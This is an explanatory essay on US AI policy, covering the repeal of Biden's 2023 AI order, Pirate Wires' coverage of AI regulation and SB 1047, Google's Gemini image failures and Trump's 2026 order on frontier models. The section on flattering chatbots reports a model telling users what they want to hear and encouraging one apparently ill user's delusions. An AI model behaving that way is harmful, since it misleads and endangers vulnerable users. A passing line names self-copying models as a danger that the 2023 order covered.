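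The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, carried out the consultation on open-weight models that the order required and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the publication of weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This left later restrictions possible, but it was far from the crackdown that the letter's signatories feared.

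Ball had a better example of pressure on open models. He complained that draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, made recommendations that open-source developers could not possibly follow. The guidelines were voluntary, and Thierer had expected a back-door regime to start that way. Trump revoked the order before it was clear whether they would have become binding rules.

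Leading American companies were still keeping their best models closed more than a year after Biden's order ended, so its reporting duty cannot explain the practice. Jiang reports in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that Musk promised in August 2025 to publish Grok 3's weights within six months. That would have made a model trained with well over 10^26 operations open-weight, but Epoch AI's entry for it, *Grok 3*, still lists the weights as closed. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in 2026 American companies generally keep their most capable models on private servers, while Chinese leaders promote open release.

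## The repeal, and what Solana and Pirate Wires said afterwards

The Republican Party promised in its 2024 election platform to repeal the order. The party criticised the order as a barrier to innovation and wanted AI development to put free speech and human flourishing first, according to the technology news site BTW Media. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order called *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, as the law firm Mintz (2025) noted.

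### What ended and what survived

Three days later Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies buy and use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argued that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact", because agencies had essentially completed their tasks by then.

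That is true of the agencies' reports and guidance, but developers had an ongoing duty to report on their largest models, and the repeal removed the basis for it. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) names Google and OpenAI among the companies that had been subject to that duty.

Other parts of Biden's policy lasted longer. A week before leaving office, he signed a separate order offering federal sites for AI data centres. Trump left it in place in January 2025, as Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters. He rescinded it that July when he issued his own order on data centres, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025). The US AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

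### Did Pirate Wires want the repeal?

No known Pirate Wires article called for the repeal before the election or welcomed it afterwards. Other right-leaning outlets explicitly supported it. For example, *Trump's AI vision* in The Blaze called the order "pernicious" and described its repeal as Trump's most significant campaign promise on AI. It objected to the order's sections on equity, climate change and "hypothetical existential risks".

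Solana did not mention the AI order in his review of 2025, which Pirate Wires (2025) published on 26 December, although the review was an obvious place to claim some credit for its repeal. He celebrated Trump's inauguration and the rise of the "tech right", and said the administration was full of people who read his publication. He also joked that Pirate Wires had "memed an EO into existence", because Trump signed an order on shower flow rates hours after the site published an essay on the subject.

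The review also barely mentions competition with China, a common argument for repeal. Solana recommended his colleague Blake Dodge's report from a technology policy conference, and described it as a gentle critique of the idea that America must sell its national forests to power data centres and beat China at AI.

Ball, the guest writer of the Pirate Wires article that came closest to judging Biden's order, also did not call for its repeal. He blamed "doomer thought" for the compute thresholds but praised Washington for correcting itself. The Senate had held forums with more than 150 people, including technology executives, academics and trade unionists, and its working group had then largely advised against rushing into onerous regulation of AI models. "The process had worked," he wrote in the summer of 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. He was contrasting Washington favourably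 with California, so his essay is poor evidence that Pirate Wires wanted the federal order repealed.

Readers can therefore only infer support for the repeal from Pirate Wires' hostility to similar rules elsewhere and its warmth towards the Trump administration, which revoked the order.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Pirate Wires argued much more directly about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Solana covered the online fighting over it in *Bugman vs. The Robots*. His colleagues' articles contain detailed objections, but these are not necessarily his own.

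Friedman objected to the bill's vagueness. She wrote in her guide that researchers would have to swear that their models posed no "unreasonable risk", though experts disagreed about what harm the models could do. She also worried about a new state agency with unelected staff, which could change the bill's thresholds from 2027. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary from the week of the veto, complained that opponents had misdescribed several provisions, including how confident a developer had to be in a model's safety and what counted as perjury. The first complaint could be made about Friedman's guide, because its opening summary made the oath sound like a guarantee, while the body explained that developers had to identify tests giving "reasonable assurance". Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake by a developer would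 not have counted.

Ball was more concerned about liability. The bill could have made developers liable for serious crimes other people committed with their models. He thought this would gradually end open-source frontier AI, since a developer cannot control a model after publishing it. He also reported venture capitalists' warning that the bill would hurt start-ups across the country, because it covered any company doing business in California.

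Brandon Scott Gorrell made the sharpest accusation on 19 July 2024, in an article that Pirate Wires (2024) headlined as a possible conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill and helped to write it. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sold tools to test AI models and had launched publicly that Tuesday. The bill required outside audits. Gorrell argued that even if an accounting firm did them, Gray Swan's products could supply the data, and Hendrycks might then profit from a market he had helped to create.

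Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether companies had done what they claimed, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Gray Swan (2024) stated that the company had no position on the bill and would not design products to meet the audit requirements. Hendrycks then announced that he would divest and stay on as an unpaid adviser, as Fortune (2024) later reported.

Gorrell had found a real potential conflict, and his article got a result, but his evidence that money motivated the bill was much weaker. According to Friedman, the audits would not have begun until 2028. The lobbying arm's senior policy counsel said Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, and his staff made the final decisions on its contents. Pirate Wires also corrected the article, which had wrongly said the new state agency could designate the auditors.

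In his November 2023 essay, Solana had portrayed AI safety advocates as believers who competed for status because they had no money at stake. Gorrell later suggested instead that one of them could get rich. Ball made both charges, but Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan is not evidence about the motives of the OpenAI directors whom Solana had criticised.

### Google's Gemini

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures, including a black George Washington, because the company had tried too hard to make its images diverse. Solana reported on the failure at length in *Google's Culture of Fear*, where people close to the project explained how it happened. When a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it to include people of various races and sexes. Google had trained that smaller model on examples from a third model,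 which worked from several pages of diversity instructions. An image generator then drew the result, with checks for prohibited content before and after. One source told Solana that the team spent about half its engineering hours on diversity.

Solana put the word "safety" in quotation marks when he described this system, but he blamed Google's management and human resources department, not the government. Biden's order had passages on equity, so a critic could easily have suggested a connection, as The Blaze did when it accused Biden's "equity agenda" of advancing censorship. Trump's replacement order also promised AI "free from ideological bias" (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*). Solana would probably have liked that aim, but his complaint about Gemini was that a private company had made a bad product for political reasons, which repealing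 a reporting requirement would not have fixed.

Solana's clearest remark on AI oversight from those months was an aside in a list of links in *Google's AI Disaster Continues*, where he noted that Sam Altman had again called for an international body to oversee AI and added "please stop". This is consistent with his annoyance, in the November essay, at Altman's lobbying. It shows that he disliked the idea of a global regulator, but not what he thought of an American reporting rule.

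### Flattering chatbots

By 2025 Solana was talking less about the AI safety movement and more about what chatbots do to their users. In an interview on 1 May he dismissed most predictions about AI as noise, according to TBPN Digest's *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein 'abundance' rebrand* (2025). He thought forecasters had too much to gain from dramatic claims for anyone to pick out the good ones. He had first felt real concern about AI when he watched a model encourage delusions of grandeur in someone who seemed mentally ill. The digest paraphrases a fragmentary transcript, so it is more reliable for his themes than for his exact words.

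Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". It has little to do with the dangers for which Biden's order required early test results, such as biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Someone who thinks flattery is the more immediate danger could reasonably conclude that the order addressed the wrong problem, though Solana is not on record as saying so.

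Pirate Wires later took a harder line in Dodge's article *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis Isn't Real*. Summarising it in his review of the year, Solana wrote that many of the people in such stories "were already, um, insane". That is compatible with his treating the chatbot's behaviour as a danger in May, since a chatbot can make an existing illness worse without causing it. But by December he was mostly mocking the press for reporting that behaviour.

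The same review promoted his essay on an internet filling up with AI-generated material and an article defending data centres against complaints about their water use. He expected the left to keep attacking data centres and driverless cars in 2026.

### Trump's own order on frontier models

Senior Trump officials had meanwhile adopted arguments similar to those in Pirate Wires. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to achieve regulatory capture. In May 2026, Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quoted both men to show how far the administration had moved. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

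The cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model announced that April. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and restricted it to selected partners. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested that the government approve AI models much as it approves medicines. The White House planned to sign a milder order on 21 May, but withdrew it at the last minute after technology executives and Trump himself objected.

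Trump signed the revised order on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The May draft had allowed 90 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The table compares the order with Biden's, based on Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

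| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None, because the framework is voluntary |
| Models covered | Capable models above a published compute threshold | Models that a classified test of hacking ability identifies, with the National Security Agency having the final say |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
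| Licensing | Not required | Not required, and the text says it authorises no such requirement |

The titles of these two analyses describe the order differently, one as light and the other as hands-on, and both descriptions are defensible. Testing a model before release is more intrusive than reading a company's report about it, but companies can refuse the testing. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not say what happens to companies that refuse, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for taking part. CSIS expects little practical change because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the renamed safety institute test their models.

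Techdirt argued that the new framework was "significantly worse" than Biden's for small companies. The White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies on how the framework would work, but did not plan to publish it. A start-up could check its training run against Biden's threshold in a few minutes, but it cannot look up a classified test. Large companies may also gain an advantage if they help shape the tests or receive other developers' models early as trusted partners.

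The complaint about secrecy is fair, but whether the framework is "worse" depends on how it affects small companies. It places no legal duty on them, and very few start-ups could have afforded a training run large enough to fall under Biden's order. The government will also reportedly exclude open models, which spares their developers the review that critics of the 2023 order feared. Big companies were on both sides of the argument this time. According to reporting that Techdirt quotes, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that tighter restrictions would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and defended open-source models in private calls and messages.

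Pirate Wires has no known article on the June order. Solana's earlier views would give him reasons to criticise it. In 2023 he wanted more transparency from the people building AI, and he asked how Microsoft's relationships with Washington would affect competition. The order's secret test and the government's role in choosing who gets early access raise both issues again. He could also defend the order as voluntary, unlike Biden's.

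Solana's silence does not prove a double standard, because he wrote no article about Biden's order either. The comparison with SB 1047 gives more reason to suspect one at Pirate Wires. It ran at least three critical articles on a Democrat's bill in the summer of 2024, and apparently none when a Republican president arranged for the government to examine new models before their release. The California bill was compulsory and carried penalties, which explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.
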